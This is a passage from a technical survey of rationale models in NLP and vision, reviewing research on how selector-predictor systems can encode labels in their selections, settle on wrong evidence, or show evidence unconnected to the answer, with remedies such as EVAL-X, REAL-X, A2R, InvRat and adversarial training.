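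Their medical example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. When troponin is abnormal, images of the heart are the best guide to a patient's risk of death, but when it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector that passed on only the appropriate image would hide the role of the blood test.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers both the pixel and the switch. A selection encodes if the fact that the selector chose it is informative about the label even to someone who already knows the selected content:

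P(label | content, and the selector chose it) ≠ P(label | content)

One of their examples uses three fair coins, *a*, *b* and *c*, each showing 0 or 1. When *c* is 1, the label matches *a* 90% of the time, and when *c* is 0, it matches *b* 90% of the time. The selector looks at *c* and passes on whichever of the other two coins matters. Given only that *a* is 1, the probability that the label is 1 is 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. Knowing that the selector chose *a* raises the probability to 0.9, because the choice reveals that *c* is 1 even though the selector never passes *c* on.

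### A predictor that never learns the code

One way to detect encoding is to give the selected text to a different model that hasn't learned the code. A model trained only on full texts is a poor choice because it may behave unpredictably on texts full of gaps, which are unlike its training data. Training a new model on the selector's output solves that problem, but the new model can learn the code just as the original predictor did.

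Jethani and colleagues address this problem with EVAL-X, a model trained on random selections. For every training example, a coin toss decides whether to keep each feature. The tosses are independent of the label, so the model can't learn the label from which features are missing and has to use the content that remains. With perfect training, it would give the correct probability of each label for any subset of the input. To test a selector, a researcher gives EVAL-X the selected features and measures how often it predicts the right label.

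REAL-X uses the same idea to build a system. Its predictor trains only on random selections of features. Its selector learns to choose the features that make that predictor as accurate as possible, with a penalty for each one selected. Since the predictor never trains on the selector's choices, it can't learn an arbitrary code in which the choice of features signals the answer.

Jethani and colleagues compared REAL-X with L2X, with another jointly trained method called INVASE, and with BASE-X, a control that they built themselves. BASE-X uses the same gradient method and penalty as REAL-X but trains the two networks jointly. These are the results on handwritten digits:

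| System | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X falls almost to chance, which is about 10% for ten digits. Comparing BASE-X with REAL-X is the most informative, because they differ mainly in joint training. BASE-X sometimes marked the digits 1 and 7 by selecting a few pixels or none.

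EVAL-X is trained on images that show about half of their pixels, so it almost never sees an image with only one pixel. Part of L2X's fall may therefore be due to unfamiliar input. Even so, L2X could not have reached 96% from the brightness of one pixel. But when a rationale contains a tenth of a long text, a low score could mean either that the selection encodes the answer or that EVAL-X was poorly trained for such inputs. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X on their synthetic data, where eleven features allow only 2,048 subsets, by training a separate model for each subset. EVAL-X gave slightly lower scores than these models but ranked the systems similarly. This check is infeasible for 784 pixels or a page of text because there are too many subsets.

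The synthetic data also contained a switch like the one in Lemma 2. REAL-X selected it every time on all three datasets. The jointly trained systems selected it between 24% and 62% of the time, although under the lemma they should never select it. Jethani and colleagues attribute these selections to incomplete training and, for L2X, to a limit that left room for extra features. REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE or BASE-X, up to 10.7% of its selections.

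On chest X-rays, the task was to distinguish enlarged hearts from normal ones. Under EVAL-X, the jointly trained systems had accuracies between 51.7% and 54.0%, little better than chance. Two radiologists ranked the selections for 50 of the images by whether they contained enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X ranked best, with an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29. These rankings measure plausibility, so they are stronger evidence that REAL-X selects useful regions than that it reveals why the system made its decisions.

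### Codes that pass the test

None of Jethani and colleagues' experiments used text. Hsia and colleagues tested EVAL-X on film reviews with a selector designed to encode. An ordinary model reads the whole review and predicts whether it is positive or negative. The selector then picks the words in the review that are most typical of the predicted label, based on how often each word occurs with each label in the training data. It uses only the predicted label from the model, so the selected words can't show how the model reached its prediction.

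The original model's accuracy was 92.5%. EVAL-X's was 83.7% with ten selected words and 92.4% with 100. Hsia and colleagues counted a drop of more than 10% as detection, so the method went undetected at both lengths. With one word, EVAL-X's accuracy was 61.5%, which counts as detection. But someone with access to EVAL-X can avoid detection even with one word, by searching the review for any word that makes EVAL-X output the desired label.

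This result shows that EVAL-X correctly registers words typical of positive reviews as evidence that a review is positive, but can't determine whether the original model relied on them. It is therefore good at detecting selections with meaningless content, like a single pixel or a comma, but poor at detecting relevant words chosen to fit a decision already made.

Puli and colleagues also found that EVAL-X can favor a selection that encodes the answer when the selection's length is limited. They prove that only selections free of encoding can achieve the highest possible EVAL-X score, because the selected content must then predict the label as well as the full input does, which leaves nothing for a code to add. But a length limit can make that score unreachable. In the coin example, the score is the average logarithm of the probability EVAL-X gives to the correct label, so higher is better.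 Showing *c* together with the coin that matters scores −0.33. If the selector may show only one coin, the best selection is the one that encodes, which hides the switch *c* and scores −0.44, while always showing *a* scores −0.61.

The same thing happened to REAL-X. Puli and colleagues built images from two pictures of cats or dogs and patches of color. The color acted as a switch, determining whether the top or the bottom picture set the label. When REAL-X could select only one part of each image, it always chose the picture that set the label and never the color. In Jethani and colleagues' tests, REAL-X had room to include the switch, which explains why it did so well there. A product that displays one passage per answer imposes the same kind of limit.

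Puli and colleagues propose a stricter score, STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score. The penalty measures how much the choice of selection reveals about the label beyond what the selected content reveals. With a large enough penalty, every selection that encodes scores below every selection that doesn't. Even a selector that always shows the same picture, relevant or not, then scores above one that finds the right picture but omits the color. The score also depends on estimated probabilities, and they warn that poor estimates can lead to wrong rankings.

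They also used STRIPE-X to test explanations from Llama 3, Meta's 2024 language model. Each review contained one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film, followed by a sentence that either left them as they were or told the reader to swap them. The model had to judge the film and list every word on which its selection depended. In more than 70% of cases it listed the correct adjective but not the sentence about swapping. So a selection can depend on words it leaves out even in a system without a separate selector and predictor, although this evidence comes from one older model and one artificial template.

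### Trojan explanations and dominant selectors

Jacovi and Goldberg use the term "Trojan explanation" for highlighted text that carries information in a way its viewers wouldn't expect. They describe three forms. The mask alone may carry the label, as in the bridge example. An arbitrary feature of the text may carry it, such as commas for one label and periods for another. Or one label may be the default, so that the absence of evidence for the others indicates it.

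Their second problem, the dominant selector, is harder to notice because the selected text looks sensible. They imagine a film review that reads, "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The system wrongly labels it negative and highlights "disappointed", but the selector actually decided because of "Iran", which occurred mostly in negative reviews in its training data. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive.

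"Disappointed" is a weak clue, because reviewers also write that they were not disappointed. For example, 60% of the reviews containing the word might be negative. If the selector passes the word on only after classifying a review as negative, then perhaps 95% of the reviews from which the predictor receives it are negative. The predictor learns from the higher rate and treats the word as a strong clue. In this scenario, the selector is also trained to imitate the words that people mark as evidence, and people tend to avoid giving a country's name as a reason for a bad review. Training therefore pushes the system to use "Iran" to classify the review but display "disappointed" as the evidence.

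EVAL-X would give the review a 60% chance of being negative, so it would still predict the same label. Its lower confidence would be the only sign that something was missing. Someone debugging the system would conclude that it had misread "disappointed" and would try to fix the wrong problem.

The example is fictional, and Jacovi and Goldberg don't show that a trained system behaved this way. They argue that nothing in the select-then-predict design prevents the selector from making a hidden prediction first and choosing text based on it, before the predictor makes its own prediction.

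### Reading decisions from the mask alone

Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether masks contain information about the answer. For each of three select-then-predict systems, they trained a separate network to guess the system's decision from its mask, without access to the words. The table compares this network's accuracy with random guessing. The 20News dataset sorts newsgroup posts into twenty topics, and Elec contains electronics reviews.

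| Dataset | Guessing | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, two labels | 50.0% | 59.7% | 62.8% | 52.2% |
| AGNews | 25.0% | 41.4% | 42.4% | 35.4% |
| IMDB film reviews | 50.0% | 69.1% | – | 54.2% |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3% | 33.5% | – | 38.9% |
| 20News | 5.0% | – | 9.5% | 11.1% |
| Elec | 50.0% | 60.8% | – | 58.4% |

Another experiment tested how well the decision could be predicted from only the length of the highlighted text and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters. These predictions were more accurate than those from the same measurements of the full text in every case, by between 0.8 and 6.6 percentage points. On IMDB, for example, accuracy was 57.8% with the highlights from Lei and colleagues' system and 51.2% with the full text.

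As Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, these results don't prove that the predictors used such signals. Selecting real evidence can also produce patterns that predict the label. "Good" is one word and "not good" is two, so a selector that always picked the decisive phrase would choose more words in negative reviews. If critics who dislike a film tend to put their verdict at the end, the position of the evidence will also predict the label. A separate network can learn these patterns even if the system's own predictor relies entirely on the words.

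Comparing with random guessing also overstates the signal if a system gives some labels more often than others, because always naming its most common decision would then beat random guessing. A predictor that receives the selected words without gaps can't see their original positions, so it can't use much of the information in the mask.

Showing that a predictor uses the code requires an intervention. An experimenter could move the selected words to other positions, or keep the positions and substitute words from another text, then check which change affects the answer. L2X is a much clearer case even without that experiment, because only the position of the pixel it selects could explain its accuracy.

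More recent work has looked for the same problem in text. Liu and colleagues show a beer review from which the selector chose only a period, and the predictor still correctly predicted that the writer liked the beer's appearance. They say they picked this example for effect. They also trained a selector to choose 10% of each review without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on its training data, while a model trained on full reviews reached about 58% on the same fragments.

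The fragments therefore contained little sentiment, but the 95% may mostly reflect memorization, since the predictor did poorly on new reviews. A useful code has to work on new texts, as L2X's did. So the experiment is better evidence that predictors learn to rely on meaningless details than that selectors and predictors learn a shared code.

In their other test, Liu and colleagues train an attacker, a second selector that looks for text that makes the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a period means "positive", the attacker can select a period from a negative review. The attacks succeeded very often against the standard system. When they also trained the predictor to favor neither label on whatever the attacker selected, the success rate fell to around 50%. Some of the original successes may have been legitimate, because a negative review can contain real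 praise.

### A classifier hidden in the selector

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, construct a system in which the rationale plainly explains nothing:

1. An ordinary classifier reads the whole text and decides whether it is positive or negative.
2. The selector passes on the first word if the decision is positive, or the first two words if it is negative.
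3. A predictor trains to reproduce the classifier's decision from what it receives.

The predictor only has to count up to two words, so the system can be as accurate as the classifier inside it. The system also satisfies the exclusion guarantee. Removing the gaps makes no difference because the number of words encodes the answer. Requiring the rationale to contain all the relevant text doesn't help either, because the selector can pass on all of it along with the cue, and the predictor can ignore everything but the cue. Zheng and colleagues note that the extra text would even make the system look more reasonable.

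The disguised version replaces the first words with sentiment words. If the hidden classifier labels a review positive, the selector passes on the three most positive words in the review, and if negative, the three most negative. A review labeled positive might come with "charming", "warm" and "funny". The classifier chose the label before the selector picked these words, even though they look like a good explanation for it. A mixed review could have supplied three equally convincing words for the opposite label.

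Zheng and colleagues point out that a single network can learn to imitate the hidden classifier and the selector together. The resulting architecture looks like an ordinary selector followed by an ordinary predictor. They argue that joint training could produce such a selector without anyone building it on purpose, though their construction doesn't show how often this happens.

They conclude that a rationale explains a prediction only if people understand how the selector chose it. Otherwise, accepting the rationale is no different from accepting the answer of a model that shows no evidence. They compare the rationale to the last internal layer of an image classifier. The final decision depends entirely on that layer, yet few people would call the layer an explanation, because they don't understand the network that produced it. The comparison is fair with respect to causation, but people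 can still use a passage, unlike that layer, to check facts.

Jacovi and Goldberg attribute the failures to the same cause but propose a different remedy. In their approach, which they call predict-select-verify, the model first answers from the full text and then selects supporting evidence. Zheng and colleagues want selection to come first, with the selector gathering evidence for every possible answer and the predictor choosing among them.

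Zheng and colleagues are right about the question that matters most to someone disputing a decision, which is what in the text led to it. In the "Iran" example, inspecting the predictor could not reveal the cause, because the cause acted on the selector. But their requirement that the selector be understood is too strong for some narrower purposes. The way REAL-X trains its predictor prevents arbitrary codes, even if nobody understands its selector. We can also learn which words influence a selector without understanding how it works, by changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" and rerunning the whole system. Zheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that a full understanding would be hard to reach, since harmless rewordings often changed which words the selectors chose.

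A selector that ranks passages by how many words they share with the question is simple enough to understand completely. It can't compute that the bridge opened in 1931, so it can't choose a passage to signal that date. But it will also miss a passage that gives the date in different words from the question's, a mistake that learned selectors are meant to avoid.

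## How joint training settles on the wrong evidence

Joint training can settle on poor evidence even when better evidence is available and no part of the system is trained to hide it. The predictor learns only from the text that the selector passes on, and the selector learns only from how well the predictor does with that text. If the selector starts with a poor passage, the predictor can learn to use it, which then rewards the selector for choosing it again. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) calls this a "chicken and egg" dilemma and compares it to discovering a law of physics, where nobody can work out the formula before knowing that mass and distance are the quantities that matter.

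### Why the worse sentence can win

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls this trap interlocking. In its example, a text has two sentences, and the selector passes one of them to the predictor. Sentence 1 predicts the answer better, but the selector happens to start by always choosing sentence 2, so the predictor learns to use only sentence 2. If the selector then switches to sentence 1, the predictor does badly because it hasn't been trained on sentences like that, and the selector goes back to sentence 2.

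Suppose a system trains on questions about when bridges opened, and every text has one sentence with the date and one with the designer's name. The name is a weak clue, since a designer works for only a few decades. A predictor trained only on the names learns roughly when each designer was active, but not how to read a date. Its loss therefore stays lower on the names, although a predictor trained on the dates would almost always be right.

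Yu and colleagues describe the situation as a game in which both parts get the same payoff, the negative of the loss, so payoffs closer to zero are better.

| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector chooses sentence 1 | −1 | −10 |
| Selector chooses sentence 2 | −20 | −2 |

Suppose the system is at −2. If only the selector switches to sentence 1, the payoff drops to −10, and if only the predictor switches, it drops to −20. They would have to switch together to reach −1. This makes −2 a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing alone. The best outcome, −1, is also a Nash equilibrium, but nothing in training pushes the system away from −2.

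### The shape of the loss

Networks change gradually, so the selector might seem able to drift towards sentence 1 while the predictor adapts. Let *p* be the probability that it chooses sentence 1. For a fixed predictor, the average loss is a weighted average of two numbers, which makes it a straight line in *p*:

- predictor fitted to sentence 2: loss = 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 8*p*
- predictor fitted to sentence 1: loss = *p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 − 19*p*

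If the predictor always takes the better of these two settings, the system's loss is the lower of the two lines. The loss rises from 2 when the selector always chooses sentence 2 to 7.3 where the lines cross, at *p* = 2/3, then falls to 1 when the selector always chooses sentence 1. If the selector starts with *p* below 2/3, training leads it to sentence 2, even though sentence 1 gives a lower loss.

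A real predictor has far more than two settings, but each one adds another straight line. The curve that follows the lowest line at each point can bend downwards but never upwards, so it is concave. Yu and colleagues prove this for the standard training objective. The low points of a concave curve are at its ends, where the selector always makes the same choice, and training can get stuck at one end even when the other is lower.

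Concavity makes the trap possible but doesn't guarantee it. A predictor that handled each sentence as well as a specialist would give the straight line 2 − *p*, which also counts as concave but slopes towards sentence 1 all the way. Yu and colleagues attribute the bend to overfitting, because one predictor that must handle several kinds of selection does worse than several specialists. A large network might be able to learn both sentences, but when *p* is near zero it almost never receives sentence 1.

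### Letting attention guide the selector

An attention-based system gives each sentence a weight, such as 0.3 and 0.7, instead of choosing one. The predictor receives a blend of both, so it always has some chance to learn from the better sentence. Yu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the loss and the predictor, this makes the loss curve convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. But the minimum is usually a mix of the two sentences, since together they contain more information than either one alone, and that mix can give the worse sentence more weight. A blend also doesn't guarantee that any sentence was excluded.

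Their method, A2R (short for "attention-to-rationale"), trains one selector with two predictors:

1. The selector gives every sentence a weight.
2. An attention predictor reads the whole text, using those weights.
3. A rationale predictor reads only the sentences with the highest weights.
4. Training lowers both predictors' losses and the gap between their predictions.

The selector learns only through the attention predictor, so no gradient has to pass through a yes-or-no choice. The finished system drops the attention predictor and keeps the rationale predictor, which receives only the selected text.

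To test A2R, Yu and colleagues deliberately trained the predictor first on only the opening sentence of each beer review, for 10, 15 or 20 passes through the data, and then trained the whole system. The opening sentence is usually about the beer's appearance. It contained the human-marked evidence for aroma in only 0.5% of the test reviews, and for palate in 0.2%. F1 here measures overlap with the words that people marked, from 0 to 100. The standard system is Lei and colleagues' design.

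| Aspect and passes | Standard: F1 | Standard: chose opening sentence | A2R: F1 | A2R: chose opening sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, 10 | 61.5 | 14.5% | 69.2 | 10.4% |
| Aroma, 15 | 49.3 | 31.2% | 51.7 | 35.7% |
| Aroma, 20 | 11.0 | 80.5% | 46.3 | 41.5% |
| Palate, 10 | 5.5 | 63.9% | 45.5 | 27.5% |
| Palate, 15 | 1.3 | 83.1% | 27.7 | 58.0% |
| Palate, 20 | 0.6 | 100.0% | 0.6 | 97.0% |

The share of opening sentences is the more direct measure because it shows whether the system moved away from them. A2R often did when the standard system didn't, but it still chose the opening sentence far too often. Prediction accuracy was a poor indicator of this problem. In the last row, the standard system got 75.6% of the labels right even though its selections missed nearly everything people had marked.

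A2R's failure in that row is hard to reconcile with the theory, which says that its convex curve should let the selector escape a bad choice. Yu and colleagues removed the penalty for the gap between the predictors, so the selector learned from attention alone, and it still chose the opening sentence 97.3% of the time. They suspect that the predictor had become so overconfident that its gradients had almost vanished.

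In a second test, a comma or period planted at the start of each review matched the label 75% of the time, which made it a weaker clue than the real evidence. For palate, the standard system chose the opening sentence in every test review, while A2R chose it in 22.0%. On reviews without the planted clue, A2R raised F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 for aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate, but made almost no difference for appearance. Early in its training on palate, the standard system chose remarks about other aspects, often more than 20% of the time. This pattern fits interlocking, but a system that is merely slow to learn would show it too.

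A2R's advantage seems smaller with BERT. In results that Liu and colleagues quote from another group's work, A2R scored between 25.4 and 29.8 on the three aspects, and the standard system scored between 20.0 and 27.6. The selections were about 10% of the text.

While FRESH avoids this problem by training its parts separately, *Learn from A Rationalist* keeps joint training but has a small model learn from a larger model's selections. In one example, the small model misclassified a film review because the review also criticized a TV adaptation, but classified it correctly after learning from the larger model. This method helps only if the larger model selects the right evidence, and it could pass on its own mistakes because it was also trained jointly.

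### Checking what the selector leaves behind

An earlier paper by the same four researchers, *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019), describes a related failure called degeneration. The selection conveys the answer through trivial details such as punctuation or position. The codes in the previous section are extreme cases, but the paper also reports one that looks more harmless.

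When trained to judge a beer's appearance from about 20% of a review's words, in no more than three pieces, the standard system tended to select colors. One review praised a beer's huge tan head and thick lacing, but the selector passed only the opening words, "dark-brown/black color", to the predictor. Most descriptions of a beer's appearance begin with its color, so the selector can nearly always find one. It can treat some colors as signs of a good rating and others as signs of a bad one, and the predictor can learn to do the same.

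If people prefer dark beers, color may also be weak but real evidence. The examples alone can't show whether it is. The system was 76.4% accurate, compared with 82.3% for a model that read everything, so the colors were at best a poor substitute for the head and the lacing.

Yu and colleagues' remedy is a complement predictor, a third network that reads only the words the selector left out and tries to predict the label from them. If the selector passes on only a color, the complement predictor can still read about the huge head and will do well. Training therefore adds this penalty to the selector's loss:

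max(0, loss of predictor − loss of complement predictor + *h*)

The penalty is zero when the complement predictor's loss exceeds the main predictor's by at least *h*. If the main predictor's loss is 0.2, the complement predictor's is 0.3, and *h* = 0.5, the penalty is 0.4, and the selector can lower it by selecting more of the useful words.

The table gives results for short reviews that cover only appearance, with about eight words selected from each. Accuracy with the full text was 87.1%. The "label-first" selector first predicts the label from the whole text, then chooses words to match it.

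| Selector | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from the remaining words |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Standard | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Standard, with complement predictor | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Label-first | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Label-first, with complement predictor | 85.3% | 73.6% |

Without the complement predictor, the label-first selector was almost as accurate as a model given the full text, but it left more evidence in the unselected text than random selection did. The few words it selected can't have been the main evidence, so they must largely have conveyed a label it had already predicted. Adding the complement predictor changed the selector's behavior a great deal and lowered its accuracy by 1.7 points, but changed the standard system only slightly.

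Even with the remedy, the remaining words predicted the label about 73% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. People who saw only the words left by the label-first selector with the complement predictor guessed the label correctly 58.0% of the time, compared with 63.5% for those left by the standard system.

The complement predictor also penalizes a good choice when the evidence is redundant. In the bridge example, passages A and B both give 1931. If the selector passes on only A, the complement predictor can still get the date from B, so training penalizes the selector for leaving B out. Something similar may have happened on AskUbuntu, the forum for computer questions, where questions contain many informative words. The selected words scored 48.6 on a measure of search quality, and the remaining text still scored 46.1.

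### A correlation created by selection

A word can become a useful clue for the predictor even if it is no clue at all in the original texts. Take 100 reviews, half positive and half negative, each of which contains both a period and a comma. Finding a period in a review says nothing about its label. But suppose the selector passes on the period in 40 positive reviews and 10 negative ones, and the comma in the rest:

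- P(positive | the review contains a period) = 50/100 = 50%
- P(positive | the selector passed on the period) = 40/50 = 80%

The predictor receives only the second kind of evidence. It correctly learns that a period accompanies a "positive" label four times out of five, although the selector created that correlation.

A chance imbalance can start the process. If the selector first passes on the period in 27 positive and 23 negative reviews, the predictor learns to assign a 54% probability to "positive" when it sees a period and 46% when it sees a comma. For a positive review, the loss is now 0.62 with the period and 0.78 with the comma, so the selector can reduce the loss by sending the period whenever it recognizes a review as positive. This strengthens the correlation between periods and positive reviews, which increases the reward for sending periods from positive reviews again.

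According to Liu and colleagues, joint training settles on the wrong evidence because it measures how well a text predicts the label given that this particular selector chose it, when it should measure how well the text predicts the label regardless of how it was selected. The two can differ even in clean data, so Liu and colleagues ran their tests on beer reviews from which Lei and colleagues had already removed the strong correlations between ratings.

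"Selection" has another meaning in work on biased data. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), selection bias arises when leaving some examples out of the dataset makes a word appear more often with one label. Liu and colleagues' correlation comes from selecting words within each review, so it can arise even when no examples are missing.

In their main demonstration, a predictor trained on random fragments reached about 95% training accuracy, while one trained on full reviews got 58% on the fragments. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* had earlier reported that a predictor trained on random tenths of beer reviews got 65.7% right on the evaluation data, where the task was to judge appearance. Random fragments therefore contain some real evidence, perhaps more than the 58% indicates, since a model trained on full reviews has no practice with fragments. But 65.7% is still far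 below 95%, so the experiment shows the first half of the loop, in which a predictor adopts meaningless clues. It doesn't test the second half, because its selector never learned from the predictor.

### Training against an attacker

Liu and colleagues use the attacker from the previous section to interrupt the loop. The attacker selects text that makes the predictor give the wrong label, and training teaches the predictor to assign each label a probability of 50% on that text. The two steps alternate, and the second step changes only the predictor.

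In the example with 100 reviews, the attacker can take a period from each of the 50 negative reviews. The predictor then has 50 ordinary cases, 40 of them positive, and 50 attacks that each count as half positive. If both kinds have equal weight, its best estimate for a period is (40 + 25)/100 = 65%, down from 80%.

Real evidence loses less because the attacker can rarely find it in reviews with the opposite label. Suppose a certain kind of praise occurs in all 50 positive reviews and 10 negative ones. If the selector passes it on from the positive reviews and the attacker from the negative ones, the estimate is (50 + 5)/60 = 92%. Liu and colleagues use this argument to answer the objection that, because many reviews contain both praise and criticism, the attacker would teach the predictor to ignore real opinions. They prove that the estimate is at least 75% if the praise is at least as common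 in positive reviews as in negative ones.

However, by the same arithmetic, the remedy makes a fully developed code less useful without ruling it out. If the selector passed on the period from every positive review and no negative one, the attacks would lower the predictor's estimate only from 100% to 75%, and it would still answer "positive". Training seems to have rarely produced such a code, since the attacks succeeded only about half the time against systems that used the remedy.

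Liu and colleagues also measured how well the selections matched human-marked evidence. They added the attacker to the standard system and to FR, a 2022 method in which the selector and predictor share the network that reads the text. These are the F1 scores for selections of about 10%:

| Dataset | Standard | Standard with attacker | FR | FR with attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
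| Beer: aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| Beer: palate | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| Hotel: location | 47.1 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| Hotel: service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 39.4 |

Every score rose, as did every score for beer selections of 20% and 30%. With BERT, FR's scores on the three beer aspects rose from 26.4–34.8 to 33.3–40.5, still much lower than with the older networks in the table.

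All the text results come from a single random starting point. Liu and colleagues argue that a gain in all twelve settings is unlikely to be luck. This is a reasonable argument about the general direction, but it doesn't make the smaller gains reliable, because Jain and colleagues had found differences of more than 30 points between runs of the standard method on another dataset. On two sets of artificial graphs, Liu and colleagues averaged five runs. The standard system improved from 36.4 to 40.0 on one and from 43.2 to 44.6 on the other, while individual runs typically varied by two to four points.

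They also compared their systems with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, after training it on the labels. It scored 60.2, 59.8 and 50.4 on the beer aspects, better than FR with the attacker on appearance but worse on aroma and palate. These scores measure only agreement with people. Llama read the whole review, and its answer did not have to depend on the words it quoted.

### Shortcuts already in the data

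Some misleading clues do correlate with the label in the training data, unlike a period that occurs equally often in good and bad reviews. In the original beer reviews, for example, remarks about taste and the overall verdict also predict the smell rating, although only the remarks about smell explain it. In *Invariant Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out that the usual objective does not favor one clue over another if they predict the label equally well.

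Their remedy uses data from several groups, which they call environments, such as different brands of beer. Suppose the label is the smell rating, and that both a remark about smell, which causes the rating, and the overall verdict, which is an effect of it, match the rating 90% of the time. Half the smell remarks are favorable in the first group, and 60% are in the second. In the second group, a favorable smell remark still means a good rating 90% of the time, but a favorable verdict now means one 92.6% of the time, because good ratings are more common.

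Chang and colleagues' system, InvRat, has one selector and two predictors. Both predictors read the selected text, but only one is also given the group the review came from. If this extra input improves its predictions, the selected text must relate to the label differently in different groups, and training penalizes the selector. This pushes the selector to choose text that predicts the label in the same way in every group.

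One test of InvRat used film reviews with added commas and periods that matched the label 90% of the time in one training group and 70% in the other. In the test data, the match fell to 10% and 30%, so the punctuation usually indicated the wrong label. The standard system selected the added punctuation in 78.2% of the test reviews and got 72.3% of the labels right. InvRat never selected it and got 87.1% right.

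A complement predictor would make this particular problem worse. The punctuation does predict the label in training, so the selector would have to select all of it to keep it from the complement predictor. Chang and colleagues left that method out of the film test for this reason, but did include it for beer reviews in which the ratings were strongly correlated. With selections of 20 words, these were the results for appearance:

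| System | Accuracy on validation reviews | F1 with human-marked evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.7% | 12.3 |
| With complement predictor | 82.6% | 14.5 |
| InvRat | 81.3% | 53.5 |

The most accurate system chose mostly the wrong words. InvRat's lead was smaller for aroma, where the complement predictor was very slightly ahead with ten-word selections.

Invariance works only if the shortcut's correlation with the label varies between groups. If the punctuation had matched the label 80% of the time in both, knowing the group would not have helped predict the label, and InvRat would not have penalized the shortcut. The method may also miss the correlations that Liu and colleagues describe, because a selector that sends periods from positive reviews can do so in every group, making the false clue look stable.

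### Reviews with a planted cause

Human annotators can't mark what a model used, so Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, controlled which words predicted the label. They gave beer reviews random labels, so that nothing in the original text could predict them. Then they changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Any model that does much better than 50% must be using these articles.

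Lei and colleagues' system and Bastings and colleagues' system both reached over 97% accuracy when trained on the altered reviews. Their selections were nearly perfect, except that at the lowest selection rate, Bastings and colleagues' system tended to take the first few words of the review, which usually included an article. Attention weights did far worse on the same data. A model with similar accuracy placed 8.6% of its attention on the articles, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

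This was an easy case because the planted clue matched the label perfectly and no other clue competed with it. In a harder version, Zhou and colleagues made the articles match the label in only one half of each review. In the other half, they changed all the articles to a single word chosen at random. Both systems again exceeded 97% accuracy and selected almost nothing but articles, but they sometimes missed informative articles and selected ones from the random half instead. Lei and colleagues' system did this more often. Zhou and colleagues think this may be because training with REINFORCE is difficult.

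Zhou and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish that the predictor "simply ignores" the random articles, which is their reason for regarding the articles as misleading. The selector reads both halves, so it could learn to select a random "the" mainly when the informative half shows that the review is positive. The word would then help predict the label, and the predictor could learn to use it, as it would the period in the example of 100 reviews. Changing only the random articles in the selected text and rerunning the predictor would show whether it uses them.

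## Choosing evidence alongside the answer or after it

A selector that runs before the predictor can hide a decision in its selection or select the wrong text, and it usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Many question-answering systems instead let one reader see the whole text and produce both the answer and the evidence. Others answer first and then look for text that supports the answer. In both cases, the part that answers can use anything in the input, whereas select-then-predict guarantees that it sees only the selected text.

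### One network with two outputs

Much work on such readers uses HotpotQA, a dataset of about 113,000 questions that each draw on two Wikipedia articles. The reader receives ten paragraphs, two of which contain the evidence, and annotators have marked the sentences that support the answer. Researchers call these questions multi-hop because the reader has to connect one fact to another. In an example from *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020), the reader has to name the country that became independent when the Cold War started. One sentence dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another gives 1947 as the year of India's independence.

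A typical joint reader uses a network such as BERT to turn every word into a list of numbers, *H*. One small layer uses *H* to find where the answer starts and ends. Another uses *H* to score each sentence as evidence, and the system displays the sentences that score above a threshold. Training minimizes the sum of the answer loss and the evidence loss.

- answer = *f*(*H*)
- evidence = *g*(*H*)

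The output of *g* never enters *f*, so deleting *g* after training or reversing its scores would not change any answer. Nishida, Nishida and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpretable and Reliable Reading Comprehension*, built a reader of this kind and chose the threshold that best matched the human-marked sentences, because the answers didn't depend on it. The answer and the displayed evidence both depend on *H*, but neither causes the other.

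Both outputs can be correct even if the selected evidence had no effect on the answer. The answer layer may have picked India because it was the only country in the text with a date of independence, while the evidence layer picked the other sentence because it mentioned the Cold War. Training on marked sentences may make the shared network give them more weight, so a connection between evidence and answer is plausible, but the design doesn't build one in.

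Nishida and colleagues compared their joint reader with a pipeline that selects sentences first and answers from those alone. When the pipeline returns "cannot answer", it adds the next-best sentence and tries again. The table includes a second test, in which the text often lacked a required sentence, making "cannot answer" the correct output. Always giving that output would have been right for 72% of the questions.

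| | Joint reader | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test: answer F1 | 72.8 | 72.9 |
| Ordinary test: evidence F1 | 85.0 | 79.8 |
| Test with missing text: answer F1 | 79.2 | 83.3 |
| Test with missing text: evidence F1 | 52.7 | 43.2 |
| "Cannot answer" when one required sentence was missing | 80.0% | 92.8% |
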